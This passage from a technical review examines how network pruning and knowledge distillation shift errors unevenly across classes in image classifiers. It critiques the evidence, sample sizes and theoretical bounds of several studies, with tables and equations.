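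Joseph and colleagues also measure the gap between the highest and lowest per-class error rates, a measure that does not depend on the reference model. They report that methods that reduced disagreements also tended to improve measures of class fairness. This supports the idea that distillation can help, although they note that the gap is sensitive to outliers, since it compares only the two most extreme classes.

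A cleaner test would use two unpruned networks trained from different random starts, one as the teacher and the other as the reference model. Distillation could then lower CEV only by reducing differences that are not specific to the teacher.

### One main architecture and about four runs

Blakeney and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one main network and one main dataset, and that they trained far fewer networks per setting than the 30 that Hooker and colleagues used. Blakeney and colleagues' recalls vary in steps of 0.25 points and their accuracies in steps of 0.0025, as averages over four runs would.

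Four runs are enough to establish the largest effects. If recall for a class varies by about 2.5 points between training runs, training noise gives the difference between two four-run averages a standard error of about 1.8 points. The combined method's gain of 26 points for shrews on the reduced data is far larger than that, but its gain of 5 points on the full data is much less certain. The papers give no spread for CEV or SDE, so we can't tell whether the table's two combinations, with CEVs of 0.00187 and 0.00199, really differ.

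The appendix of *Simon Says* adds experiments with VGG16, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. The researchers read the results as further evidence that distillation reduces disparity. But the experiments test only one distillation method, flow of solution procedure, so they can't show whether the ranking of methods on CIFAR-100 would hold elsewhere.

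Removing the same share from every layer could also have contributed to the disparity. In the traffic classifier that Biswas studied, this rule disconnected nearly half of the first layer's filters, and the classifier collapsed. Using a single size threshold for the whole network, at the same total sparsity, prevented the collapse. ResNet32x4 lost a similar share of its first-layer filters at 45% filter sparsity. It kept 77% accuracy, so it did not collapse, but a less uniform rule might have affected some classes differently.

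### Filters compared with single weights

The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) listed a critical open problem: how methods other than gradual magnitude pruning affect individual classes and groups. To compare filter pruning with single-weight pruning directly, a study would prune the same network both ways, match the pruned networks on accuracy or size, and report recall for every class over many runs. None of the studies discussed here, including those from 2025 and 2026, does this.

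The large regression by Paganini comes closest, because it includes four methods that remove channels and three that remove single weights. It predicts that two classes that start 10 points apart end up about 0.7 points closer together after channel pruning than after magnitude pruning of single weights within each layer. This is weak evidence that channel pruning affects classes more evenly, because the regression also predicts that channel pruning reduces accuracy more steeply as sparsity rises, and gaps between classes tend to shrink when a network is failing on all of them. The regression has no term for whether rare or complex classes lose more accuracy under one kind of pruning than the other.

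Good and colleagues' slopes also suggest little difference at moderate sparsity between CHIP, which removes channels, and the lottery ticket method, which removes single weights. This is only a rough comparison, because the two methods started from networks with different accuracies.

More recent work shows that filter pruning without retraining can harm some classes far more than others. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2025), in *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs*, pruned ImageNet networks for small tasks, each with two randomly chosen classes and 30 images per class. The existing methods they tested trace each prediction back through the network and remove the filters that contributed least. Once accuracy on one class starts to fall, the signal for that class weakens, so its filters appear less important and are more likely to be removed in the next round. In their VGG16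 experiments, accuracy on one class then collapsed quickly, until the network predicted only the other.

The more uneven methods still left the weaker class more accurate for much of the pruning. When Yasui and colleagues recalculated each filter's contribution after every round, the weaker class's accuracy, averaged over all pruning levels up to 95%, was 49% in one run and 40% in another. Removing filters with small weights instead gave 34% and 33%, and eventually reduced accuracy to almost zero in every class, which made the results more even. They didn't retrain the network because they had so few images, so the same spiral may not occur in a network that trains for another 120 epochs.

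Pruning can also be used to erase one class from a network while keeping it accurate on the rest. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (2025) reduced recall for one CIFAR-10 class from 96% to zero in a ResNet-18, while average recall for the other nine fell from 94.1% to 90.3%. The method deliberately targets the parts of a network on which a class depends, so these results are little evidence of how often ordinary pruning erases a class by accident.

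Newer filter-pruning methods are still often compared on overall accuracy, even when they use information about classes. *Enhanced Structured Lasso Pruning with Class-wise Information* (2025) uses this information to choose what to remove from a VGG network. On CIFAR-100, it removes 71% of the parameters and reports an accuracy of 73.96% or 73.99%, depending on the variant, slightly above the unpruned network. *Dynamic Sensitivity Filter Pruning using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning For DCNN's* (2025) fine-tunes its pruned networks with the original model as the teacher, and reports that a VGG-16 with half of its filters pruned keeps 99.26% of its original accuracy on CIFAR-10. These overall figures don't show whether pruning raised the error rates of a few classes.

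## How distillation changes a student's errors by class

Blakeney and colleagues distilled a network while pruning it, which makes the two effects hard to separate. More often, developers choose a small network from the start and train it with a teacher. Comparing this student with its teacher also measures the effect of the student's smaller size. Researchers can avoid this by comparing it with a plain student, a network of the same size trained on labels alone.

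Distillation can appear to harm a class when the distilled student is compared with its teacher, but to help when it is compared with a plain student of the same size. Suppose the teacher recognises 80% of cats, the plain student 68% and the distilled student 72%. The distilled student is 8 points worse than its teacher because the smaller size lowered accuracy by 12 points and distillation recovered only 4 of them.

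*AgriKD* (2026) compares a distilled student network with its teacher at identifying leaf diseases. On potato leaves, where some classes are much rarer than others, the student's accuracy was 0.41 points lower than the teacher's, but its macro F1, the unweighted average of all the classes' F1 scores, was 1.03 points lower. The student therefore probably lost the most on rare or difficult classes. But the same small network might have done even worse on them if it had been trained without a teacher.

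In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture, so the teacher is much like a student trained without distillation. Comparing the distilled student with either one therefore gives nearly the same result.

Even when a distilled student differs from a plain one, the difference may have little to do with what the teacher learned, because any teacher also softens the labels. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, therefore added a control "teacher" that gives every class the same probability. In one self-distillation experiment on TinyImageNet, a 200-class set of small images, students of the control teacher reached 65.7% accuracy, students of the real teacher 64.4%, and plain networks 64.0%. When a ResNet-50 taught a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the student reached 70.3% with the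 real teacher and 68.4% with the control. The two main studies of distillation and class errors, by Lukasik and colleagues and by Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, lack this control.

### Losses in ImageNet's worst classes

In the ImageNet result described earlier, a ResNet-34 taught another ResNet-34, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points on average but fell by 2.6 points in the ten worst classes. Lukasik and colleagues also tried other depths. The table gives the change in accuracy in the ten worst classes relative to the plain student, with the change in overall accuracy in brackets.

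| Student | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-34 teacher | ResNet-18 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.43 (+0.39) | – | – |
| ResNet-34 | −2.05 (+0.39) | −2.60 (+0.42) | – |
| ResNet-18 | −1.00 (−0.09) | −3.60 (+0.15) | −3.80 (−0.13) |

Accuracy on the worst classes fell in all six teacher-student pairs, including the four in which overall accuracy rose. Lukasik and colleagues saw no clear link between these drops and the difference in size between teacher and student. But for a given student, the drop was smaller with a deeper teacher. This would be expected if students copy their teachers' mistakes, since deeper teachers make fewer.

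The individual figures are uncertain. Ten ImageNet classes have only 500 test images between them, so a drop of 2.6 points is 13 images. The ResNet-50 pair lost 0.4 points in this experiment but 1.6 in another, where the researchers did not stop the teacher's training early. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, although the six pairs are not independent, because they share some networks and all use the same test images.

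### Classes the teacher has barely learned

On other datasets, accuracy on the weakest classes sometimes improved. All the results below come from self-distillation. In the long-tailed datasets, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest.

| Dataset | Classes measured | Plain student | Distilled student | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | Worst one | 60.3% | 64.7% | +1.9 |
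| CIFAR-100 | Worst one | 45.7% | 49.0% | +1.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Worst ten | 52.1% | 54.7% | +1.9 |
| ImageNet | Worst ten | 23.6% | 22.0% | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | Worst ten | 2.3% | 0.9% | +2.2 |

On balanced CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose by 3.33 points, which is only about three more test images classified correctly. The 2.5-point gain across the ten worst classes is stronger evidence that distillation helped.

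On long-tailed CIFAR-100, distillation raised the student's overall accuracy by 2.17 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 1.46 points. The paper's summary attributes this drop to the single worst class, but its detailed results show 0% accuracy on that class with or without distillation. Across the ten worst classes, correct answers fell from about 23 to 9 out of 1,000, and random guessing would get about 10 right. The student trained without distillation had therefore hardly learned these classes, so distillation removed very little useful accuracy.

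Rarity alone does not determine which classes lose accuracy under distillation. In long-tailed CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class rose 4.4 points, and Lukasik and colleagues suggest that a network can sometimes learn a class from few images. If the most common class kept all its images, the rarest class had 50 images in long-tailed CIFAR-10 and 5 in long-tailed CIFAR-100.

In the table, distillation helped classes that the plain student recognised about half the time or more, and hurt classes that it recognised less than a quarter of the time. In self-distillation, the plain student's recall is a good guide to the teacher's, so the effect may depend on how well the teacher has learned the class. Five results from four datasets are too few to establish this. But this dependence would also explain why rare classes gained so much when Blakeney and colleagues distilled during pruning, since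 their teacher had probably seen many more images of those classes than the student had.

### How a teacher's mistakes reach the student

To find out why some classes lose accuracy, Lukasik and colleagues calculated a margin for every test image in long-tailed CIFAR-100. The margin is the probability a network assigns to the correct class minus the highest probability it assigns to any other class. A large negative margin means that the network confidently predicts a wrong class.

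One study sorted the classes into ten groups by the teacher's accuracy. In five of the groups, the teacher's average margin was negative, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher in those groups. The study's proposed explanation is that a student learns to reproduce its teacher's outputs on the training images and then behaves like the teacher on new images, including repeating the teacher's confident mistakes.

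The groups show only that teacher and student fail on the same classes, which two networks trained separately on the same data would also tend to do. The researchers got better evidence by reducing the teacher's influence on classes it handled badly. Recall in the ten worst classes rose to 4.2%, higher than for either the plain student or the ordinary distilled student. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) starts from a similar diagnosis and rebalances the outputs of a teacher trained on long-tailed data.

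The distillation weight $w$ determines how directly mistakes can pass to the student. At a temperature of 1, the student's loss on an image is smallest when its probabilities equal a mixture of the label $y$ and the teacher's probabilities:

$$p^{*} = (1 - w)\,y + w\,p^{\text{teacher}} .$$

Suppose a teacher gives a training picture of a shrew a 20% probability of being a shrew and 70% of being a mouse. With $w = 0.8$, the student's target is 36% shrew and 56% mouse, so it learns the wrong answer. With $w = 0.2$, the target is 84% shrew and 14% mouse. If $w$ is 0.5 or less, the correct label always has the largest share.

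In *PCoreSet*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this mixture to prove that if a teacher's probabilities always fall into a few clusters, so do those of any student that fits the mixture closely. The student's clusters shrink roughly in proportion to $w$. The proof assumes a close fit on every possible image, which no training method guarantees. In their experiments, distilled students matched the predicted clusters better than plain students.

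Lukasik and colleagues used $w = 0.2$ on ImageNet, so those students never had a training target that favoured a wrong label. On CIFAR-100 they used $w = 1$, which removes the labels from the loss. But they point out that a large teacher probably labels all its training images correctly. The mistakes must therefore reach the student less directly, perhaps through the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong classes.

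Mason-Williams and colleagues used ResNet-50 teachers to train ResNet-50 students on TinyImageNet with $w = 0.9$. Ordinary teachers labelled 99.98% of the training images correctly, and their students repeated the teacher's wrong answers on test images only about 0.2 points more often than the best control did. New teachers trained on randomly distorted images labelled only 84% of the training images correctly, although their test accuracy was about 64%, compared with 61% for the ordinary teachers. Their students repeated the teacher's wrong answers about 12 points more often than the control did. A teacher that is unsure or wrong on the training images evidently passes on more of its mistakes, even if it classifies test images more accurately.

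In these experiments, agreement with the teacher rose more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward copying errors. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, because agreement on wrong answers had more room to grow. The published averages imply that plain networks already agreed with the second kind of teacher on at least 85% of the images it got right and at most 73% of those it got wrong. Closer imitation barely improved accuracy, which rose from 64.0% to 64.2%.

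### Why a student can be worse than its teacher

Copying alone does not explain why a student of the same size would do worse than its teacher on weak classes. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* that students exaggerate their teachers' confidence levels, which may be the reason. In all the image experiments, when a teacher had low confidence in its prediction, the student tended to have even lower confidence, on the training images, the test images or both.

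For a simple linear model, distillation provably strengthens ordinary training's tendency to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. If the teacher has learned 95% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one, a student trained on its outputs for the same time learns $0.95^2$, about 90%, of the strong pattern but only $0.5^2 = 25\%$ of the weak one.

This exaggeration could explain accuracy losses in rare classes if recognising them depends on weak patterns. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test that explanation. They argue that the same exaggeration helps distilled students achieve higher average accuracy.

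Lukasik and colleagues tested amplification by using each student as the teacher for the next. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, recall in the ten worst classes fell from 3.0% for the plain network to 0.9% after one round and zero after two. Overall accuracy rose from 44.2% to 45.5%, then dipped to 45.2%. Recall in the worst classes was already very low, so this is weak evidence about classes the network recognizes reasonably well. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) shows that students trained to protect their worst class can do better on it than their teachers, so amplification is avoidable.

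### Temperature and the teacher's pattern of errors

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou studied how temperature affects how closely a student resembles its teacher. They trained five networks per setting with $w = 0.8$ and used Welch's test to count the classes whose recall had changed relative to overall accuracy. They distilled a ResNet-56 into a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

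| Temperature | CIFAR-100: differ from plain student | CIFAR-100: differ from teacher | ImageNet: differ from plain student | ImageNet: differ from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 77 | 314 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 169 | 237 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 212 | 193 |
| 8 | 13 | 6 | 346 | 138 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 408 | 86 |
| 20 | 19 | 13 | 427 | 77 |
| 30 | 14 | 15 | 315 | 152 |
| 40 | 9 | 16 | 223 | 238 |

At $T = 2$, the distilled student is hard to distinguish from one trained without distillation, so the 314 ImageNet classes on which it differs from the teacher mostly reflect its smaller network. At $T = 10$, it differs from the teacher on only 86 classes, not far above the 50 or so expected by chance, even though its overall accuracy is 70.8% and the teacher's is 76.1%. The student's accuracy therefore appears to be distributed across classes in much the same way as the teacher's, though this is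 based on only five runs.

The ImageNet pattern also appeared when a large vision transformer taught a small one. As $T$ rose from 2 to 10, the number of classes on which the distilled student differed from the plain student rose from 83 to 426, and the number on which it differed from the teacher fell from 397 to 78. The evidence on CIFAR-100 is weaker, because the rise from 6 to 11 classes that differ from the teacher is small enough that chance could explain much of it.

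Higher temperatures have this effect because they make the student match more of the teacher's scores. With the factor $T^2$ in the loss, training pushes the student's score for class $i$ in proportion to

$$T\left(p_{i}^{\text{teacher}} - p_{i}^{\text{student}}\right),$$

with both probabilities calculated at temperature $T$. Take the earlier cat photograph, for which the teacher's scores are 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck, and the student's are 3, 3 and 0.

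| Temperature | Push on cat | Push on dog | Push on truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.39 | −0.37 | −0.02 |
| 4 | +0.57 | −0.29 | −0.28 |
| 20 | +0.57 | −0.15 | −0.42 |

At $T = 1$, the student learns almost nothing about trucks from this picture. At higher temperatures, it also learns the probability the teacher assigns to each wrong class. Across many images, these probabilities show which classes the teacher represents as similar and therefore tends to confuse. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation helped less when the student learned from the teacher's top label instead of its probabilities, which confirms that the probabilities of wrong classes are useful.

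Changing the distillation temperature cannot correct what a teacher has learned. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) trained students on a tenth of CIFAR-100's training images at temperatures from 1 to 32. A wide teacher's student reached only 47.3% accuracy even at its best temperature, while a narrow teacher's student reached 63.7%.

### Why very high temperatures fail

The student stops becoming more like the teacher at very high temperatures. On ImageNet, the trend continues to $T = 20$ and then reverses. By $T = 40$, the CIFAR-100 student again resembles a plain one, and their accuracies are 68.6% and 68.4%. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute this to the teacher's probabilities, which become so nearly equal that they convey little information.

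That explanation is incomplete, because the factor $T^2$ compensates for the flattening. With this factor, a student at a very high temperature learns to match the teacher's raw scores. The loss formula printed in the paper omits the factor. Without it, the labels would dominate the loss as the temperature rose, which would explain the return to a plain student at $T = 40$. But the teacher's influence would also have weakened between $T = 2$ and $T = 10$, where the student moved closer to the teacher.

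Alternatively, a small network may be unable to match all of the teacher's scores. Hinton and colleagues found that intermediate temperatures worked best for very small students, possibly because the lowest scores are mostly noise.

No single temperature is best for accuracy either. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), which distils on blended pairs of images, accuracy fell slightly but steadily from $T = 4$ to $T = 10$. *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026) found that the best value depends on the teacher's training. High temperatures worked better for pretrained teachers with little fine-tuning, probably because long fine-tuning erases some of their information about how classes relate.

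### A changed class may have gained

As with pruning, a class flagged as changed has not necessarily got worse. On ImageNet, the student distilled at $T = 10$ was 2.2 points more accurate overall than the plain student, so in total the classes gained more than they lost. A class whose recall stayed at 90% might still be flagged, because it would have needed 92.9% to keep pace with overall accuracy.

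Becoming more like the teacher does not always improve the student. On CIFAR-10, distillation reduced the number of images that either the teacher or the student classified as a cat and the other classified as a dog. This helps only where the teacher was right, because a student that copied the teacher's tendency to misclassify cats as dogs would also disagree with it less.

### Students of teachers trained to ignore misleading cues

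Developers sometimes train a teacher to ignore cues that usually go with a class but do not define it, such as water behind a seabird. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether students of such teachers also ignore these cues. They used two image datasets: Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was sex. They divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, such as waterbirds on land, and measured accuracy in the worst group.

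The distilled students were less robust than their teachers, and kept more of the corrections when the two networks were similar in size. Comparing them with plain students, trained with the same correction methods but no teacher, is more informative because the comparison with teachers also includes the effect of shrinking the network. On the image datasets, the plain student did better on the worst group in 13 of 15 combinations of teacher and student size, by as much as 7.5 points. The distilled students were usually one or two points more accurate on ordinary test images.

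This result resembles the ImageNet results of Lukasik and colleagues, in which average accuracy rose but accuracy fell on the part of the data where it was already lowest. Cheng and colleagues suspect that matching the teacher's scores reintroduces some of the teacher's remaining reliance on the cue. The published comparison averages several methods and gives no significance tests, so the individual differences are less certain than the overall direction.

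### Which results conflict

The two main studies' ImageNet results are compatible. Both compare distilled students with students trained without distillation, but Lukasik and colleagues measured the ten worst classes, while Mohammadshahi and Ioannou counted changes in either direction among all 1,000. The ten worst classes can lose accuracy even if hundreds of others gain. The training settings also differed greatly. Lukasik and colleagues used $w = 0.2$ and a temperature of 0.9, which makes the teacher's probabilities slightly sharper. Their results do not establish what would happen to the worst classes at $w = 0.8$ and $T = 10$, and Mohammadshahi and Ioannou do not report worst-class accuracy.

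The disagreement about temperature is harder to resolve. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that raising the temperature made students less similar to their teachers, the opposite of the ImageNet trend. Their experiments covered small language models, and they compared predictions on individual examples. A student could match its teacher's recall for every class and still miss different images, so both findings could be true. The loss function printed in their paper also omits the $T^2$ factor. If their code did too, raising the temperature would also have weakened the teacher's influence. Measuring both per-class recall and agreement on individual examples in the same image networks, with $T^2$ included, would settle the disagreement.

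The results on groups within classes conflict more directly. Cheng and colleagues found that distillation usually widened the gap between the worst group and the average, while Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found smaller gaps between demographic groups in distilled students than in students trained without distillation. Both studies used CelebA, but with different tasks and measures. Cheng and colleagues also trained most of their undistilled students with methods designed to protect weak groups, which leaves less for distillation to improve.

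## Why a few classes absorb most of the added error

Class rarity is the obvious explanation for pruning's uneven damage, but it can't be the only one. Good and colleagues found that heavy pruning also widens recall gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of training images. A better explanation would also apply to balanced data and predict which classes get worse. The explanations below are about pruning. In distillation, students can also learn their teacher's mistakes.

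### A limit on each group's added loss

The most detailed theory comes from Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*. It applies to any division of the images into groups, including classes. They measure damage as excessive loss, the average loss on a group's images after pruning minus the average before. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $\bar\theta$ the same weights with the pruned ones set to zero, and $J_a$ the average loss on group $a$. Then

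$$R(a) = J_a(\bar\theta) - J_a(\theta).$$

Write $\Delta = \bar\theta - \theta$ for the change in the weights. A second-order Taylor expansion around the trained weights gives

$$R(a) = \Delta^{\top} g_a + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H_a \Delta + O(\|\Delta\|^3).$$

The gradient $g_a$ describes how steeply the group's loss rises or falls as each weight changes. The Hessian $H_a$ describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly those slopes change. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the weight change, so it is negligible when pruning changes the weights very little.

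By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\Delta^{\top} g_a$ is at most $\|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\|$. It reaches that value only if pruning happens to move the weights straight up the group's slope. The curvature term is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\|\Delta\|^2$, where $\lambda(H_a)$ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upward fastest. Together,

$$R(a) \le \|g_a\|\,\|\Delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda(H_a)\,\|\Delta\|^2 + O(\|\Delta\|^3).$$

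All groups share one network, so $\|\Delta\|$ is the same for each. Ignoring the remainder, the limits on their added loss can differ only because of gradient norm and curvature. For example, if $\|\Delta\| = 0.5$ and two groups both have curvature $\lambda = 2$ but gradient norms of 0.1 and 0.9, pruning can add at most 0.30 to the first group's loss and 0.70 to the second's.

### How a small group gets a large gradient

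At a minimum of the training loss, the total gradient is zero. The training loss is an average over all images, so each group's gradient counts in proportion to the group's size. With group $a$ of 450 images and group $b$ of 50,

$$\frac{450}{500}\,g_a + \frac{50}{500}\,g_b = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_a = -\tfrac{1}{9}\,g_b .$$

The gradient norms are therefore in the ratio 1 to 9. Tran and colleagues conclude that small groups have larger gradients, higher limits on how much loss pruning can add and, typically, larger losses after pruning.

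The minus sign weakens this conclusion because the two gradients point in opposite directions, so a small weight change that raises one group's loss through the gradient term lowers the other's. If the change adds 0.09 to the small group's average loss, it subtracts 0.01 from the large group's, and the total is unchanged because 50 × 0.09 = 450 × 0.01. Pruning could equally help the small group and hurt the large one. The same cancellation holds for any number of groups. Gradients at a minimum can explain how loss moves between groups, but the overall increase has to come from curvature and the remainder.

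The link between group size and gradient norm also depends on having exactly two groups. Tran and colleagues state it for any two groups in a dataset, but their proof sums the gradients of only two groups. Suppose three groups have 500, 400 and 100 images, and their gradients along a single direction are 0.8, −1 and 0. The weighted total is zero, as the proof requires, but the smallest group has the smallest gradient norm.

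If the gradients of two equal-sized groups sum to zero, their norms must be equal. Across the 100 equal-sized classes of CIFAR-100, the norms can differ even when the gradients sum to zero, but class size doesn't cause the differences. Scarcity therefore can't explain disparities on balanced data.

The theorem is also least reliable at the sparsities where disparities are largest. If the weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, removing the half closest to zero would change the weight vector by 27% of its length, and removing the closest 90% would change it by 75%. With changes that large, the remainder that the theorem neglects could be larger than the terms in its bound. Developers also usually fine-tune after pruning, which can recover most of the lost accuracy, and a bound on the damage before fine-tuning doesn't show which classes will recover.

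### Evidence from faces

Tran and colleagues tested the theory on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs of people. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict ethnicity, so the groups they compared were also the network's classes. The largest class, White, has 42% of the images, and the smallest, Others, has 7%. The results are averages over ten repetitions.

Before pruning, the White class had high accuracy and a small gradient norm, while the Others class had much lower accuracy and a larger norm. As sparsity increased, accuracy on Others dropped sharply, while accuracy on White stayed stable and rose at the highest sparsity levels. VGG-19, a larger network, behaved similarly.

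This pattern fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a damaged network predicts the most common label more often. That would raise recall for White and lower it for Others, regardless of either group's gradients. False positive rates would help distinguish the two explanations, but the results cover only accuracy within each group.

In another experiment, Tran and colleagues changed group size directly by repeating one group's images 5, 10 or 20 times in the training data of a ResNet-50 that predicted gender. Men initially had a larger gradient norm than women, but a smaller one after enough repetition. This is good evidence that a group's weight in training affects its gradient, but not that a large gradient leads to a large loss under pruning. The initial difference also fits the theory poorly, because the dataset has about as many men as women, so their norms should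 have been nearly equal at a true minimum. Training may have stopped before reaching a minimum. It also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which keeps the gradient of the image loss from reaching zero.

More pruning does not always widen the gap between groups. In a small convolutional network that predicted ethnicity, the gap between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 points at 30% sparsity and 13.4 points at 90%. The theoretical upper limit on each group's loss rises with sparsity, but the actual loss can lie anywhere below it.

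A second result in the paper applies to balanced data. A group's gradient norm is at most the average, over its images, of the prediction error times the output's sensitivity to the weights. Classes that are hard to classify can therefore have large gradients even if they have as many images as the others. However, this comes close to restating the observation the theory was meant to explain, that classes with many errors before pruning tend to gain more of them.

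### Images close to the boundary

The curvature term leads to a more useful explanation. For a network that chooses between two classes, let $s$ be the score it gives an image, $p$ the resulting probability of the positive class, and $y$ the correct answer, 0 or 1. Tran and colleagues show that

$$\lambda(H_a) \le \frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{(x,y)\in a}\left[\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla s\|^2 + |p-y|\,\lambda(\nabla^2 s)\right].$$

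(Their paper uses one symbol for both $s$ and $p$, but the derivatives in the proof are with respect to the score.) The factor $p(1-p)$ measures closeness to the decision boundary, where the network switches from one label to the other. It is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. An image at 50% can thus contribute about 25 times as much curvature as one at 99% with the same sensitivity to the weights.

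On UTKFace, the groups with the most curvature also had the largest gradients and the lowest accuracy, and were closest to the decision boundary on average. Each comparison included only two to nine groups, so the experiments can't separate the effect of curvature from that of gradients or difficulty.

When two classes look alike, a small change in scores can move errors from one to the other. Suppose a network gives one cat photograph probabilities of 52% for cat and 48% for dog, and another 99% and 1%. The cat and dog scores (logits) differ by 0.08 for the first photograph and by 4.6 for the second. If pruning raises the dog score by 0.2 relative to the cat score, the network will label the first photograph "dog" but still label the second "cat". The same shift corrects any dog that the network had narrowly labelled "cat". Recall therefore falls for cats and rises for dogs, but hardly changes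 for trucks, which have few images near the boundary with either class.

The added error can concentrate in classes that look alike even when all classes are the same size. CIFAR-100 has many such classes, including maples and oaks, and boys and girls. This explanation is also consistent with the human study by Hooker and colleagues, in which the images that changed label under pruning were more likely to require a fine distinction.

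Classes close to the boundary are exposed, but closeness alone does not determine which of them will lose accuracy. Cats and dogs share the same boundary, so a shift could favour either. If the direction of the shift were random in every training run, the changes would largely cancel over 30 networks. But Hooker and colleagues flagged hundreds of ImageNet classes at 90% sparsity, which means that pruning often pushes a class the same way each time and that something other than closeness must set the direction. For example, one class may be more varied than its neighbour, so that its images are harder to group together with fewer weights.

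### Atypical images and spare capacity

A class can also be vulnerable because some of its images are unlike the rest. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tests the long-tail theory, in which each class is a mixture of subtypes and some subtypes have very few examples. For example, most training pictures of bicycles might show them from the side, while only one shows a bicycle from above. A general rule for bicycles won't cover that picture, so the network has to memorise it, which helps it classify similar pictures in the test set.

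Here an image counts as memorised if networks trained on it label it correctly much more often than networks trained without it. The study matched memorised training images with the test images they most helped networks classify, and the pairs usually looked alike. On CIFAR-100, different architectures memorised mostly the same images, so memorisation depends heavily on the data. It played a much smaller role on MNIST, where digits vary little and every class has many examples.

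If pruning leaves less room for exceptions, the classes with the most exceptions should lose the most accuracy, even when all classes are the same size. An experiment in *AC/DC* (2021) supports the premise. Its training method alternates between sparse phases, in which most weights are zero, and dense phases, in which all weights can train. *AC/DC* gave 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them.

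Without data augmentation, the network memorised the random labels in the dense phases but went back to giving most of those images their true labels in the sparse phases. With augmentation, which varies the images during training and makes memorising harder, a ResNet-20 at 90% or 95% sparsity memorised very few random labels and gave almost 90% of the images their true labels.

Forgetting a wrong label is an improvement, but a network with too little capacity to memorise random labels may also have too little to memorise unusual images that are correctly labelled, such as a bicycle seen from above. The experiment doesn't test this or break down the results by class. *Understanding the Effect of the Long Tail on Neural Network Compression* (Dam, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) examines more directly whether disagreements between a compressed network and the original are related to memorised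 training images. Explaining class disparity would also require knowing how many such images each class contains and whether that number predicts how much accuracy the class loses.

*Attend Who is Weak* (2022) similarly argues that equal class sizes in CIFAR-100 or ImageNet can hide differences in how hard the classes are and how their features are distributed. In its medical localisation task, pruning reduced accuracy much more on the foreground than on the background, and foreground accuracy fell by a large margin on some images. The study uses those images to identify what is hard for the network to learn, without relying on class labels.

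Pixel entropy, which Paganini linked to lower accuracy after pruning, is only a rough proxy for how many unusual examples a class contains. A class of near-identical photographs of gravel would have high entropy but no unusual examples to memorise.

### Rare diseases

The broadest recent evidence on class frequency comes from medical imaging. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned two convolutional networks on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using four pruning methods, sparsities up to 95% and three random seeds. In the X-ray training set, the most common label has 44,625 images and the rarest has 88.

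Rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their average precision at lower sparsity than common classes did, and they lost a larger share at 95% sparsity. Average precision measures how well the network ranks a class's images above all others, so it doesn't change if the network shifts its score for that class by the same amount on every image. The losses therefore can't come only from the pruned network falling back on common labels, although that could explain the UTKFace results.

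But relative changes in average precision favour common classes, because a network that ranks images at random still has an average precision roughly equal to the class's share of the test set. This share is 38% for the most common X-ray label, "No Finding", and 0.3% for the rarest in the test set, calcification of the aorta. If the network fell to random ranking, the common class would lose only about 46% of a starting score of 0.70, while the rare class would lose nearly 99% of a starting score of 0.20. Part of the trend at 95% sparsity could come from this difference, especially for random and magnitude pruning, which had nearly destroyed the networks by then. This is less of a concern for SNIP, a method that estimates how much each weight affects the loss. Its networks declined much more slowly, and rare classes still tended to lose more.

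SNIP and GraSP, two of the four methods, chose which weights to remove before the networks learned the medical task. Tran and colleagues' theorem starts from a trained network, so it doesn't apply to these methods. Rare classes apparently lose accuracy both when a sparse network has to learn them and when pruning damages what a network has already learned. This suggests that limited capacity is a cause, though the study did not compare sparse networks with small dense ones.

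Khalid and colleagues suggest that networks develop redundant features for common diseases, so losing some weights does little harm, but rely on a few pathways for rare ones. They did not test this hypothesis. They retrained the networks after SNIP and GraSP pruning but not after random or magnitude pruning, so differences between the methods are not due only to which weights were removed.

### Changes in internal features

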